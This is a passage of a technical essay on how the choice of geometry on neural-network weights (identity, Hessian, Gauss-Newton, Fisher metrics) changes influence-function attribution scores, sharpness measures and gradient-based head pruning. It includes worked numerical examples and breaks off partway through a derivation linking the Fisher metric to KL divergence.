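# How the choice of geometry on a neural network's weights shapes claims about what the network learned

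## What does it mean to give a model's weights a geometry?

A neural network is a function whose output $f(x,\theta)$ depends on an input $x$ and a list $\theta$ of $d$ adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a loss, a number that is large when the outputs fit the training data badly. Large language models have billions of weights, and a single weight rarely means much on its own, so people who study what a network has learned tend to compare entire weight settings, or changes to them. For example, they ask whether an edit was small, or whether two training examples push the weights in similar directions. The answers depend on how we choose to measure length and angle, because a list of numbers doesn't by itself determine either.

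Giving a model's weights a geometry means choosing a metric, which assigns a positive-definite matrix $M(\theta)$ to each weight setting $\theta$. Under this metric, a small change $\delta$ in the weights has squared length $\delta^\top M\delta$, and two changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ have inner product $\delta^\top M\delta'$. Positive-definite means that every nonzero change has a squared length above zero.

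Four kinds of claim about trained networks depend on the choice of geometry. Attribution claims are about which training examples mattered most for an output. For example, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) searched for the training text behind the outputs of language models with up to 52 billion weights. Editing claims are about what a deliberate change to the weights leaves intact. Decomposition claims are about how the weights divide into parts or directions, each with its own function, such as storing memorized text. Claims from weight statistics are about how well a model learned, judged by numbers such as the size of the weights or the sharpness of the loss around them.

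The most common choice is the Euclidean or identity metric, $M=I$, under which the squared length of a change is $\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2$. It treats all weights equally, in whatever units they are stored. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) observe in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that most work uses this metric implicitly.

A change of units shows why the assumption matters. Grosse (2022), in *Lecture 3* of a course on training dynamics, uses the example of switching from minutes to seconds. Suppose a model predicts $wx$ from a duration $x$. In seconds, the number $x$ is 60 times larger, so $w$ has to be 60 times smaller to give the same predictions, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ becomes 60 times larger. One step of gradient descent at the same learning rate therefore moves the weight 3600 times as far relative to its size,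 even though the data and the model haven't changed.

### Gradients and directions of movement

For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the loss changes by approximately $g^\top\delta$, where $g=\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of partial derivatives. So $g$ maps a change in the weights to a number. Mathematicians call $g$ a covector and $\delta$ a vector. In a computer both are arrays of $d$ numbers, so people easily treat them as the same thing, but their units differ. If a weight is in kilograms, a change in it is also in kilograms, while the derivative is in loss per kilogram. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) describes this mismatch in programming terms, saying that subtracting a raw gradient from the weights fails a type check.

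A metric supplies the conversion. Take the problem of finding the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A longer step along an uphill direction always raises the loss more, so the problem has an answer only for steps of a fixed length. Maximizing $g^\top\delta$ subject to $\delta^\top M\delta=1$ gives, by the usual method of Lagrange multipliers, $g=\mu M\delta$ for some positive number $\mu$, and hence

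$$\delta\;\propto\;M^{-1}g .$$

With $M=I$, the matrix drops out of the formula, and the gradient seems to be a direction even without a metric. Ollivier (2013), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, describes ordinary gradient descent as the case of the identity metric. Another metric can give a quite different steepest direction. For two weights with $g=(1,1)$ and $M=\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, it is $(1,\,0.01)$, almost entirely along the first weight, whereas under the identity metric both weights move equally. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, compare this to a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contour lines on a map. On a sheared map, the same procedure produces a different route.

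### The matrices in common use

The main alternatives to the identity matrix come from curvature. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, and let $L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)$ be the average over $N$ examples.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $H=\nabla^2_\theta L(\theta)$. It describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. At a minimum, a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Away from a minimum, the Hessian is not in general a metric, because it can have negative eigenvalues, which would give some movements a negative squared length.

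The Gauss-Newton matrix is one of two terms that make up the Hessian. Write $u_i=f(x_i,\theta)$ for the network's outputs on example $i$, $J_i$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, and $A_i$ for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The chain rule gives

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top A_iJ_i}_{G}\;+\;\frac1N\sum_i\sum_k\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_{i,k}}\,\nabla^2_\theta u_{i,k}.$$

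The first term, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the curvature the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the weights. For losses that are convex in the outputs, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. The second term, the residual, vanishes when the network fits every training example perfectly, because the derivatives $\partial\ell_i/\partial u_{i,k}$ are then zero. It is also small when the network is nearly linear in its weights, as very wide networks can be. Otherwise it may be substantial. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) caution in *Better Hessians Matter* that $G$ is usually preferred because of work on optimization, which does not show that the residual is irrelevant to influence functions.

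$G$ also depends on where one splits the computation into an inner function and an outer loss, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. The standard split is at the network's outputs. If one puts the whole network into the outer part, the "Gauss-Newton matrix" is just the Hessian.

The Fisher matrix applies when the outputs define a probability distribution $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over labels:

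$$F=\frac1N\sum_i\;\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x_i)^\top\right].$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how fast the model's output distribution changes as the weights change. *Fisher information* (Grosse, 2013) recommends starting from its description as the second derivative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small weight change $\delta$, the divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the change, averaged over the training inputs, is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, whichever distribution comes first. The labels $y$ in the definition of $F$ are sampled from the model. Using the observed labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which Kunstner and colleagues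 argue does not in general capture curvature.

The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal when the loss is the negative log-probability of the label and the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family. This covers classification with cross-entropy loss on the logits (the scores a network produces before they become probabilities), including next-token prediction in language models. It also covers squared error when the label is modeled as normally distributed with fixed variance. In these cases $A_i$ does not depend on the label, so it is the same whether the label comes from the data or from the model.

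A network that outputs both the mean and the logarithm of the variance of a normal distribution does not meet the condition. Its $A_i$ depends on the label and has a negative eigenvalue whenever the label differs from the predicted mean. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) gives this model as an example of using the Fisher matrix where the Gauss-Newton matrix might not be well defined.

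Even where $F$ and $G$ agree, they are usually not metrics. In a network with more weights than the data can determine, some movements of the weights leave every output on the training data unchanged. Both matrices give these movements length zero, so neither has an inverse. The usual fix is damping, which replaces $G$ by $G+\lambda I$ for a small positive $\lambda$. This mixes in the Euclidean metric, though people often introduce it as a numerical convenience. Along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $s$, the inverse of the damped matrix multiplies a gradient by $1/(s+\lambda)$. This factor is close to $1/s$ when $s$ is much larger than $\lambda$, but when $s$ is much smaller it is close to $1/\lambda$, the value the Euclidean term $\lambda I$ would give alone. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point through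 the training objective, where damping is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^\star\|^2$ on the Euclidean distance from the trained weights $\theta^\star$.

### The influence function

Attribution asks for a comparison between gradients, and the influence function is the best-known way to make one. It estimates how the trained weights would respond if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Give example $m$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, and let $\theta(\epsilon)$ be the minimizer of $L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

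$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_m(\theta(\epsilon))=0 .$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. Differentiating and then setting $\epsilon=0$ leaves

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+g=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}g,$$

where $g=\nabla\ell_m(\theta^\star)$ is the example's gradient. Now take some quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question, and call its gradient $q$. By the chain rule it changes at the rate $-q^\top H^{-1}g$. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon=-1/N$, which changes the quantity by about $\frac1N\,q^\top H^{-1}g$. If the quantity is a test loss, a positive value means that the loss would rise without the example, so the example was helping.

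Koh and Liang interpret $H^{-1}$ as measuring the resistance of the other training data. A gradient has a large effect if it points in a direction where the other data hardly constrain the weights, because moving the weights that way barely raises the loss on those data.

The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and weights exactly at its minimum, but neural networks meet neither condition. Recent work such as *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore follows the practice of replacing $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, which is always invertible when the loss is convex in the logits. The rest of the formula stays the same, but the quantity it estimates is no longer exactly the effect of retraining.

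### One form for most scores

The influence score has the form

$$q^\top M^{-1}g ,$$

with $q$ the gradient of the query (the output under study), $g$ the gradient of the training example and $M$ a chosen matrix. The same expression comes out of the geometry alone. To find the inner product of two gradients under a metric $M$, convert each to a direction, $M^{-1}q$ and $M^{-1}g$, and take the inner product of the directions: $(M^{-1}q)^\top M(M^{-1}g)=q^\top M^{-1}g$.

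Many methods differ mainly in their $M$. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives several of them from a thought experiment in which one trains a finished model a little further, once with an example and once without it. If one approximates the loss as linear and penalizes Euclidean movement, the difference between the two runs on the query is proportional to $q^\top g$. This score is called Grad-Dot and is also the final-checkpoint case of TracIn. If one keeps the curvature term, $M$ becomes $H+\lambda I$ and the score becomes a damped influence function.

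Other methods take their scaling from the optimizer. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent size, which is roughly equivalent to using a diagonal $M$. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, supports this kind of scaling and cites LESS, a method that compares an example's Adam direction with the query's gradient. K-FAC and EK-FAC, which make curvature practical to compute in large models, approximate $G$ and fit the same form.

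Koh and Liang show what $H^{-1}$ contributes in a simple example, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. They scored the training images against a test image of a 7. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 was necessarily scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the inner product of two images. With $H^{-1}$, many of the 7s were scored as harmful, including one that, to the model, is very different from the test 7. The theory behind the formula applies here because logistic regression is convex. In a companion test on all ten digits, the predicted effects closely matched those of actual retraining.

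### Two coordinate systems, or two weight settings

Two lists of numbers can describe the same function for two different reasons. One is reparameterization, in which the same weight setting of one network is written in two coordinate systems. For example, a positive weight $x$ could be stored as $\sqrt x$, with the formula for the loss adjusted to match. Surace and colleagues work through the loss $(x-1)^2$, starting from $x=2$. Gradient descent in $x$, run in continuous time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, follows the path $1+e^{-2\eta t}$. Gradient descent in $\sqrt x$, translated back into $x$, follows $1/(1-\tfrac12e^{-8\eta t})$. When $\eta t=\tfrac14$, the first path has reached 1.61 and the second 1.07. The paths differ because each uses the identity matrix in its own coordinates as the metric, and these are two different metrics. Converting the metric along with the coordinates, by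 a fixed rule, gives the same path in both.

In a symmetry the coordinates stay put and there are two weight settings, which happen to compute the same function. The standard example is a two-layer network $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. For any $b>0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(bz)=b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying the first layer by $b$ and dividing the second by $b$ therefore leaves every output as it was:

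$$\tfrac1b W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bW_1x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x).$$

With one weight per layer and $b=10$, the setting $(1,\,1)$ becomes $(10,\,0.1)$. The two settings give the same function, but the Euclidean distance between them is about 9. The same small edit also affects them differently. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises a positive output by 10 percent at $(1,\,1)$ and doubles it at $(10,\,0.1)$.

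The rescaling also changes the gradients. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that it divides the first layer's part of the gradient by $b$ and multiplies the second layer's part by $b$. Suppose that in a larger network of this kind the first layer contributes $+1$ to the dot product $q^\top g$ and the second contributes $-0.5$, for a total of $0.5$. Because $q$ and $g$ are both gradients, rescaling with $b=2$ divides the first contribution by 4 and multiplies the second by 4. The contributions become $0.25$ and $-2$, and the total becomes $-1.75$. The training example now counts as harmful instead of helpful, even though the network's outputs have not changed.

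Keeping careful track of the metric does not remove this difficulty. Kristiadi and colleagues show that doing so removes inconsistencies under reparameterization, but they leave symmetry aside as a separate problem. The identity metric is well defined at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, but it gives different results at the two points. The Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices assign zero length to a small step along the rescaling curve because the step changes no output. With damping, the step's whole length comes from the Euclidean term $\lambda I$.

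*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists many symmetries besides rescaling, including reordering the hidden units of a layer. In the attention layers of a language model, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the key weights. A measure that is unaffected by layer rescaling may still change under these other symmetries. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives this caution about weight statistics designed to be scale-invariant.

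## Which results survive a change of coordinates?

A score computed from gradients may partly reflect an arbitrary choice of units for the weights. That depends on how the matrix $M$ in $q^\top M^{-1}g$ changes when the units change.

### The transformation rules

Let $\psi=\varphi(\theta)$ be new coordinates for the same weights, where $\varphi$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and let $C$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial\psi_i/\partial\theta_j$. Kristiadi and colleagues give one rule each for small weight changes, gradients and metrics:

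$$\delta\to C\delta,\qquad g\to C^{-\top}g,\qquad M\to C^{-\top}MC^{-1}.$$

Converting a single weight from kilograms to grams gives $C=1000$ and divides the metric by a million, so a change in the weight keeps the same length.

If all three follow their rules, the score stays the same:

$$(C^{-\top}q)^\top\,(C^{-\top}MC^{-1})^{-1}\,(C^{-\top}g)=q^\top C^{-1}\,CM^{-1}C^\top\,C^{-\top}g=q^\top M^{-1}g .$$

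Gradients always transform correctly, by the chain rule, so only the matrix $M$ needs checking. If $M$ is computed from its definition in the old coordinates, applying the same definition in the new coordinates must give $C^{-\top}MC^{-1}$. The identity matrix usually fails this test because its definition gives $I$ in both coordinate systems, while the rule requires $C^{-\top}C^{-1}$. The two are equal only if $C$ is a rotation or reflection. Rotating the coordinates therefore preserves plain dot products between gradients, but changing units does not.

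The rule for weight changes is exact only in the limit of small changes. Suppose a weight $x$ is stored as $s=\sqrt x$. At $x=\tfrac14$ the derivative $dx/ds=2s$ equals 1, so a small step in $s should change $x$ by about the same amount. Adding 0.1 to $x$ gives 0.35, while adding 0.1 to $s$ gives $x=0.6^2=0.36$. With a step of 1, the results are 1.25 and 2.25. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* bounds this mismatch using the second derivatives of the coordinate change. The mismatch is zero for affine changes (a linear map plus a shift). It doesn't affect influence scores, because they are rates of change, but it can matter for weight edits of ordinary size.

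### The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Applying the chain rule twice gives the Hessian in the new coordinates:

$$H'=C^{-\top}HC^{-1}+\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}\,\nabla^2_\psi\theta_k .$$

At an exact minimum every $\partial L/\partial\theta_k$ is zero, so the sum vanishes and the Hessian transforms like a metric. By the calculation above, $q^\top H^{-1}g$ is then the same in all coordinates, provided that $H$ is invertible. This is expected because the score is the rate at which the query changes as the minimizer moves, and the minimizer is the same network in any coordinates.

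Away from a minimum the sum remains, and it can be large. For example, at $x=\tfrac14$ the loss $(x-1)^2$ has gradient $-1.5$ and second derivative 2. In the coordinate $s$, where $x=s^2$, the loss is $(s^2-1)^2$. Its gradient is still $-1.5$, but its second derivative is $12s^2-4=-1$. The rule for metrics gives 2, and the extra term adds $-3$. If a training example and a query both have gradient $-1.5$, the example's score is $1.125$ in $x$ and $-2.25$ in $s$, so the example changes from helpful to harmful.

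A change of coordinates can add a term to the Hessian that vanishes at an exact minimum, but trained networks rarely sit at one. Affine changes never add this term because their second derivatives are zero. *Unnatural Algorithms in Machine Learning* (2023) shows that Newton's method, which steps along $-H^{-1}\nabla L$, is consistent only under affine changes. A change of units therefore doesn't affect an undamped Hessian score. Weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of a weight vector separately, is a common non-affine change. Kristiadi and colleagues show how to correct the Hessian by subtracting a compensating term, but calculating that term requires a metric.

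The Gauss-Newton matrix needs no repair. It is an average of terms $J_i^\top A_iJ_i$, which contain only first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In new coordinates the chain rule turns $J_i$ into $J_iC^{-1}$, and $A_i$ stays as it was because it concerns only the outputs and the loss. Hence

$$G'=\frac1N\sum_i C^{-\top}J_i^\top A_iJ_iC^{-1}=C^{-\top}GC^{-1}$$

at every weight setting, whether or not it is a minimum. The extra term in the Hessian comes entirely from the residual, the part that $G$ leaves out. In the example above, with $x$ as the output, $G$ is 2 in both coordinates at $x=\tfrac14$, and the score is $1.125$ in both.

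*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* proves this invariance for all matrices of the form $J^\top AJ$. The Fisher matrix has that form, and so does the empirical Fisher, which critics say does not in general capture curvature. Invariance is therefore weak evidence that a matrix measures the right thing.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose we want to know which of two training examples, A and B, mattered more for a query. The model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and near its minimum at $(0,0)$ the training loss is $2a^2+\tfrac12b^2$, so the Hessian is $H=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The query's gradient is $q=(1,1)$, and the training examples have gradients $g_A=(2,0)$ and $g_B=(0,1)$.

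The dot product puts A first, with a score of 2 against 1. The Hessian reverses the order. It divides A's score by 4, because the rest of the data hold $a$ firmly in place, so A gets $0.5$ and B still gets 1. With damping $\lambda$ the scores are

$$\frac{2}{4+\lambda}\ \text{ for A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\ \text{ for B},$$

and A overtakes B once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. For very large $\lambda$ the scores are nearly proportional to the dot products, a limit that *Steering by Influence* also points out.

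If we store $a$ as $a'=10a$ and change nothing else, the loss becomes $0.02a'^2+\tfrac12b^2$, so the Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(0.04,1)$. The gradients become $q=(0.1,1)$, $g_A=(0.2,0)$ and $g_B=(0,1)$.

| Score | A, with $a$ stored as $a$ | B, with $a$ stored as $a$ | A, with $a$ stored as $10a$ | B, with $a$ stored as $10a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Hessian, no damping | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
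| Hessian, $\lambda=1$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.50 |
| Hessian, $\lambda=2$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| Hessian, $\lambda=10$ | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The dot product now ranks B first, with a score 50 times A's. The undamped Hessian scores are unchanged. With damping, A's score is $0.02/(0.04+\lambda)$, which is below B's for every $\lambda\ge0$.

A much smaller rescaling, such as a factor of 1.5, would have had the same effect. If we store $a$ as $ka$, A overtakes B at $\lambda=2/(2-k^2)$ when $k$ is below $\sqrt2$, and never when $k$ is larger. Readers can therefore learn little from a damping value unless they also know the units of the weights.

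### How far each matrix can be trusted

The same test works for the other matrices in common use. The table assumes that each matrix has an inverse.

| Matrix $M$ | Coordinate changes that, in general, leave all scores the same |
|---|---|
| Identity | Rotations, reflections and shifts |
| Hessian at a minimum | All smooth invertible changes |
| Hessian elsewhere | Affine changes |
| Gauss-Newton, Fisher or empirical Fisher | All smooth invertible changes |
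| Only the diagonal of one of these three | Changes that act on each weight separately |
| Gauss-Newton plus $\lambda I$ | Rotations, reflections and shifts |

K-FAC is less sensitive to changes of coordinates than the diagonal but more sensitive than the full matrix. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to find the training data behind particular components of a language model, and it interprets the score as an inner product under the Fisher metric. For the EK-FAC approximation, it accordingly claims only a reduced sensitivity to "certain parameter scalings".

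Adam's scaling resembles the diagonal of the empirical Fisher but survives fewer changes of coordinates. Multiplying a weight by $k$ divides its average squared gradient by $k^2$, as the rule for metrics requires. Adam uses the square root of that average, which falls only by a factor of $k$. *Preconditioned Norms* (2025) shows that Adam is therefore not consistent even under separate rescaling of each weight.

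How much this matters in real networks is an empirical question. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested it on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. People sometimes rank heads by the size of their gradients to decide which ones to remove. Kim used the symmetry between query and key weights, multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$. Gradients follow the same rule here as under a change of coordinates. If the query and key gradients have lengths $r_Q$ and $r_K$, the head's squared gradient becomes

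$$\frac{r_Q^2}{c^2}+c^2r_K^2 ,$$

which has no upper limit as $c$ varies. Provided that these lengths are nonzero, one can go through the heads in any order and make each gradient larger than the last. Kim concludes that every possible ranking is available without changing the function.

In 66 tests on layers of language classifiers, rescaling did not change the predictions, but in the median test only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a sentiment classifier before and after rescaling. The two lists differed in four heads, and the pruned models reached 50.92 and 94.84 percent accuracy.

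Kim chose these scales deliberately, and ordinary trained models are less lopsided. Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance the query and key weights in eight public models. Milder rescalings also did less damage. In one set of tests, the average overlap among the top three heads was 0.787. But some compression tools rescale weights on purpose before pruning, so the problem can arise even when no one is trying to cause it.

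Several remedies, including multiplying each gradient's length by the length of the corresponding weights, made the rankings agree in all 66 tests. Kim warns that consistency doesn't make a ranking useful. Two rescaled versions of a model can agree on which heads to remove and both lose accuracy when those heads are removed.

### The sharpest direction depends on two choices

People often describe a curvature matrix by its eigenvectors, and call the one with the largest eigenvalue the sharpest direction. The equation $Hv=sv$ looks as though it involves only $H$. But $Hv$ is the change in the gradient as the weights move along $v$, so it is a covector, while $v$ is a direction. Setting one equal to a multiple of the other takes a metric:

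$$Hv=s\,Mv .$$

The sharpest direction maximizes $\delta^\top H\delta$ among steps with $\delta^\top M\delta=1$, so it depends on how we choose to measure both curvature ($H$) and length ($M$). Standard software solves for this direction with $M=I$.

In the two-weight example, the eigenvalues are 4 along $a$ and 1 along $b$, so $a$ is the sharpest direction. If $a$ is stored as $10a$, the eigenvalues become $0.04$ and 1, and $b$ is the sharpest direction. If $a$ is stored as $2a$, both eigenvalues are 1, and every direction is equally sharp. Any positive-definite curvature matrix becomes the identity in some coordinates, so the matrix alone does not distinguish any direction from the others.

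Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of $M^{-1}H$ at a minimum are the same in all coordinates if $M$ transforms along with $H$. Storing $a$ as $10a$ turns $M=I$ into $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,1)$, and dividing the new Hessian, $\mathrm{diag}(0.04,1)$, by this gives 4 and 1 again. The eigenvalues still depend on the initial choice of $M$. In a language model, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher metric, so measuring Gauss-Newton curvature relative to that metric would make every nonzero eigenvalue 1. Any ranking of directions by Gauss-Newton curvature in such a model must therefore use some other metric, usually the identity.

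Some facts about $G$ hold in all coordinates, including the number of positive and zero eigenvalues and the set of weight changes $\delta$ with $G\delta=0$, which leave the training outputs the same to first order. The claim that a direction has no first-order effect on the training outputs is therefore about the network, while the claim that it is among the ten sharpest also depends on the metric.

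The difference matters when a method uses a numerical cutoff. In their influence experiments, Hong and colleagues avoid dividing by tiny numbers by inverting only eigenvalues whose size exceeds a threshold and setting the rest of the inverse to zero. In the two-weight example, a threshold of 0.1 keeps both directions when $a$ is in its original units. When $a$ is stored as $10a$, the same threshold drops the first direction, and A's score falls from $0.5$ to zero.

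### When the curvature matrix has no inverse

Damping is one remedy for a $G$ that has no inverse. Another is a generalized inverse, any matrix $G^+$ that satisfies $GG^+G=G$. Many matrices do, and whether the choice among them matters depends on the range of $G$, the set of all vectors of the form $Gv$.

Suppose both gradients lie in the range, so that $q=Gu$ and $g=Gv$ for some $u$ and $v$. Then

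$$q^\top G^+g=u^\top GG^+Gv=u^\top Gv ,$$

and $G^+$ has dropped out. Every generalized inverse gives the same score, and so does every coordinate system, because $u$ and $v$ transform as directions and $G$ as a metric.

If $q$ lies outside the range of $G$, there is a direction $n$ with $Gn=0$ and $q^\top n\neq0$. Moving the weights along $n$ affects the query but, to first order, none of the training outputs. For any vector $w$, the matrix $G^++nw^\top$ is also a generalized inverse of $G$, because $Gn=0$ eliminates the added term. Replacing $G^+$ with this matrix changes the score by $(q^\top n)(w^\top g)$. If $g\neq0$, we can choose $w$ to make this change any number, so the score depends entirely on which inverse we use.

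The gradient of a training example usually lies in the range of $G$. With cross-entropy or squared-error loss, it does so whenever $G$ includes that example. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* uses a similar condition to define the natural gradient, $F^{-1}\nabla L$, when $F$ has no inverse.

A query's gradient, however, may lie outside the range, because the query may concern an input unlike anything in training. Its gradient can then have a component in directions that the training data happen not to constrain. Exact symmetries can't cause this, because a step along one changes no output on any input, so gradients have no component in that direction. *Directions That Don't Drift* (Guerrero, 2026) proves this for the symmetry that rotates an attention head's query and key weights together.

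The usual choice is the Moore–Penrose inverse. Among all steps that solve $Gy=g$, it picks the shortest in Euclidean length, which brings the identity metric back in. An example from van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance properties of the natural gradient in overparametrised systems*, shows the effect. A model has output $w_1+w_2$ and its objective is the square of the output. At $(2,1)$ the gradient is $(6,6)$, and

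$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Moore–Penrose inverse gives the step $(3,3)$. If we store half of $w_1$ instead of $w_1$, repeat the calculation and convert the result back to the original coordinates, the step is $(4.8,\,1.2)$.

Both steps change the output by 6. Van Oostrum and colleagues argue that this agreement is what matters, because a model's performance depends on its outputs and many weight changes have the same effect on them. They are right about the outputs used to compute $G$, but other outputs can get different scores in different units. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ multiply two features that both equaled 1 throughout training, and the query input has only the first feature, then the gradient of its output is $(1,0)$, which lies outside the range of $G$. The score is 3 in one set of units and 4.8 in the other, and the training data cannot determine which is right because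 the two features never appeared separately.

Adding a little damping doesn't avoid the choice of geometry. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$ approaches the Moore–Penrose step for any $g$ in the range of $G$. If $g$ lies outside that range, perhaps because the sample used to estimate $G$ excluded the example whose gradient is $g$, the score can contain a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, so its size depends on the damping value.

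### Any metric is consistent if it transforms with everything else

In each failure that involved the identity matrix, someone changed the coordinates and then used the identity matrix again instead of transforming the original metric. Kristiadi and colleagues reply that the fault lies in this omission, not in the Euclidean metric. Any metric, including $I$, gives the same results in all coordinates if it is written explicitly and transformed by the rule for metrics.

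The two-weight example bears them out. When $a$ becomes $10a$, the identity becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,1)$. A's dot-product score is then $0.02/0.01=2$, as it was originally. Its damped score is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.04+0.01\lambda}=\frac{2}{4+\lambda},$$

which is also the original value, so A overtakes B at $\lambda=2$ again.

Kristiadi and colleagues conclude from this that invariance is a poor reason to prefer the Fisher matrix. Its advantage here is convenience, because software computes it from derivatives, which follow the chain rule automatically, whereas someone has to transform the identity matrix by hand.

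Two researchers who agree on a metric in one coordinate system will agree in every other if both follow the transformation rules, but the rules don't determine which metric to start from. Suppose one researcher starts from the identity in the coordinates $(a,b)$ and another from the identity in $(10a,b)$. In the first coordinates, their metrics are $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$. By dot product, the first researcher ranks A highest and the second ranks B highest, and each ranking stays the same under any correct change of coordinates. The rankings differ because the researchers disagree about how far a change in $a$ moves the network.

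Mathematical convention doesn't always provide a default metric either. Guerrero trains attention layers whose query and key matrices must have orthonormal columns. The set of such matrices has two standard metrics, and the part of the gradient that rotates the columns among themselves is twice as large under one as under the other. Guerrero chooses between them partly for compatibility with the optimizer.

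Kristiadi and colleagues also note that the choice of optimizer usually implies a metric, so the stored coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. If gradient descent trained the network in the coordinates $(a,b)$, the identity metric in those coordinates helped determine which weights it reached. This is a reason to use that metric when studying how training unfolded. It is a weaker reason when studying the finished function, which another optimizer might have reached by a different route.

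## Is the Fisher metric the natural choice?

Any metric gives consistent answers if people transform it correctly, so consistency is no reason to choose one metric over another. But many researchers regard the Fisher metric as special. They argue that weights matter only through the predictions they produce, so a weight change should count as large if it changes the predictions a lot. They also cite a 1972 theorem by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov that singles out the Fisher metric among all metrics on probability distributions.

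### The case for measuring behavior

*Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* recommends measuring changes by "what the network does" rather than by the stored numbers, so that arbitrary choices about how to represent the network don't affect how it learns. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026), which is about training a network on new tasks without losing old ones, gives the usual two reasons for choosing the Fisher metric. The metric assigns a change the same length in all coordinates, and it approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

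*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) applies the argument to activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. One can apply any invertible linear map to the activations and cancel it in the next layer. This can change the distances between activations, but it doesn't change the predictions. Picozzi concludes that a model's behavior has a privileged geometry but its internal representation does not.

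Picozzi also tested whether ten language models agree on how to rank pairs of texts by distance. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for Fisher distances between next-token predictions and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. Some of this gap is expected, because training pushes all the models toward the same predictions but constrains their activations much less.

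The link to the KL divergence takes only a few lines. Fix an input, and let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability of label $y$. With averages taken over labels sampled from $p_\theta$, the divergence between the distributions before and after a small weight change $\delta$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(y)-\log p_{\theta+\delta}(y)\big]\approx-\delta^\top\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big]-\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y)\big]\,\delta .$$

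The first term is zero. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, its average under $p$ is the sum of $\nabla p$ over all labels, which is the gradient of the total probability, and the total is always 1. For the second term, differentiating again gives

$$\nabla^2\log p=\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}-(\nabla\log p)(\nabla\log p)^\top .$$

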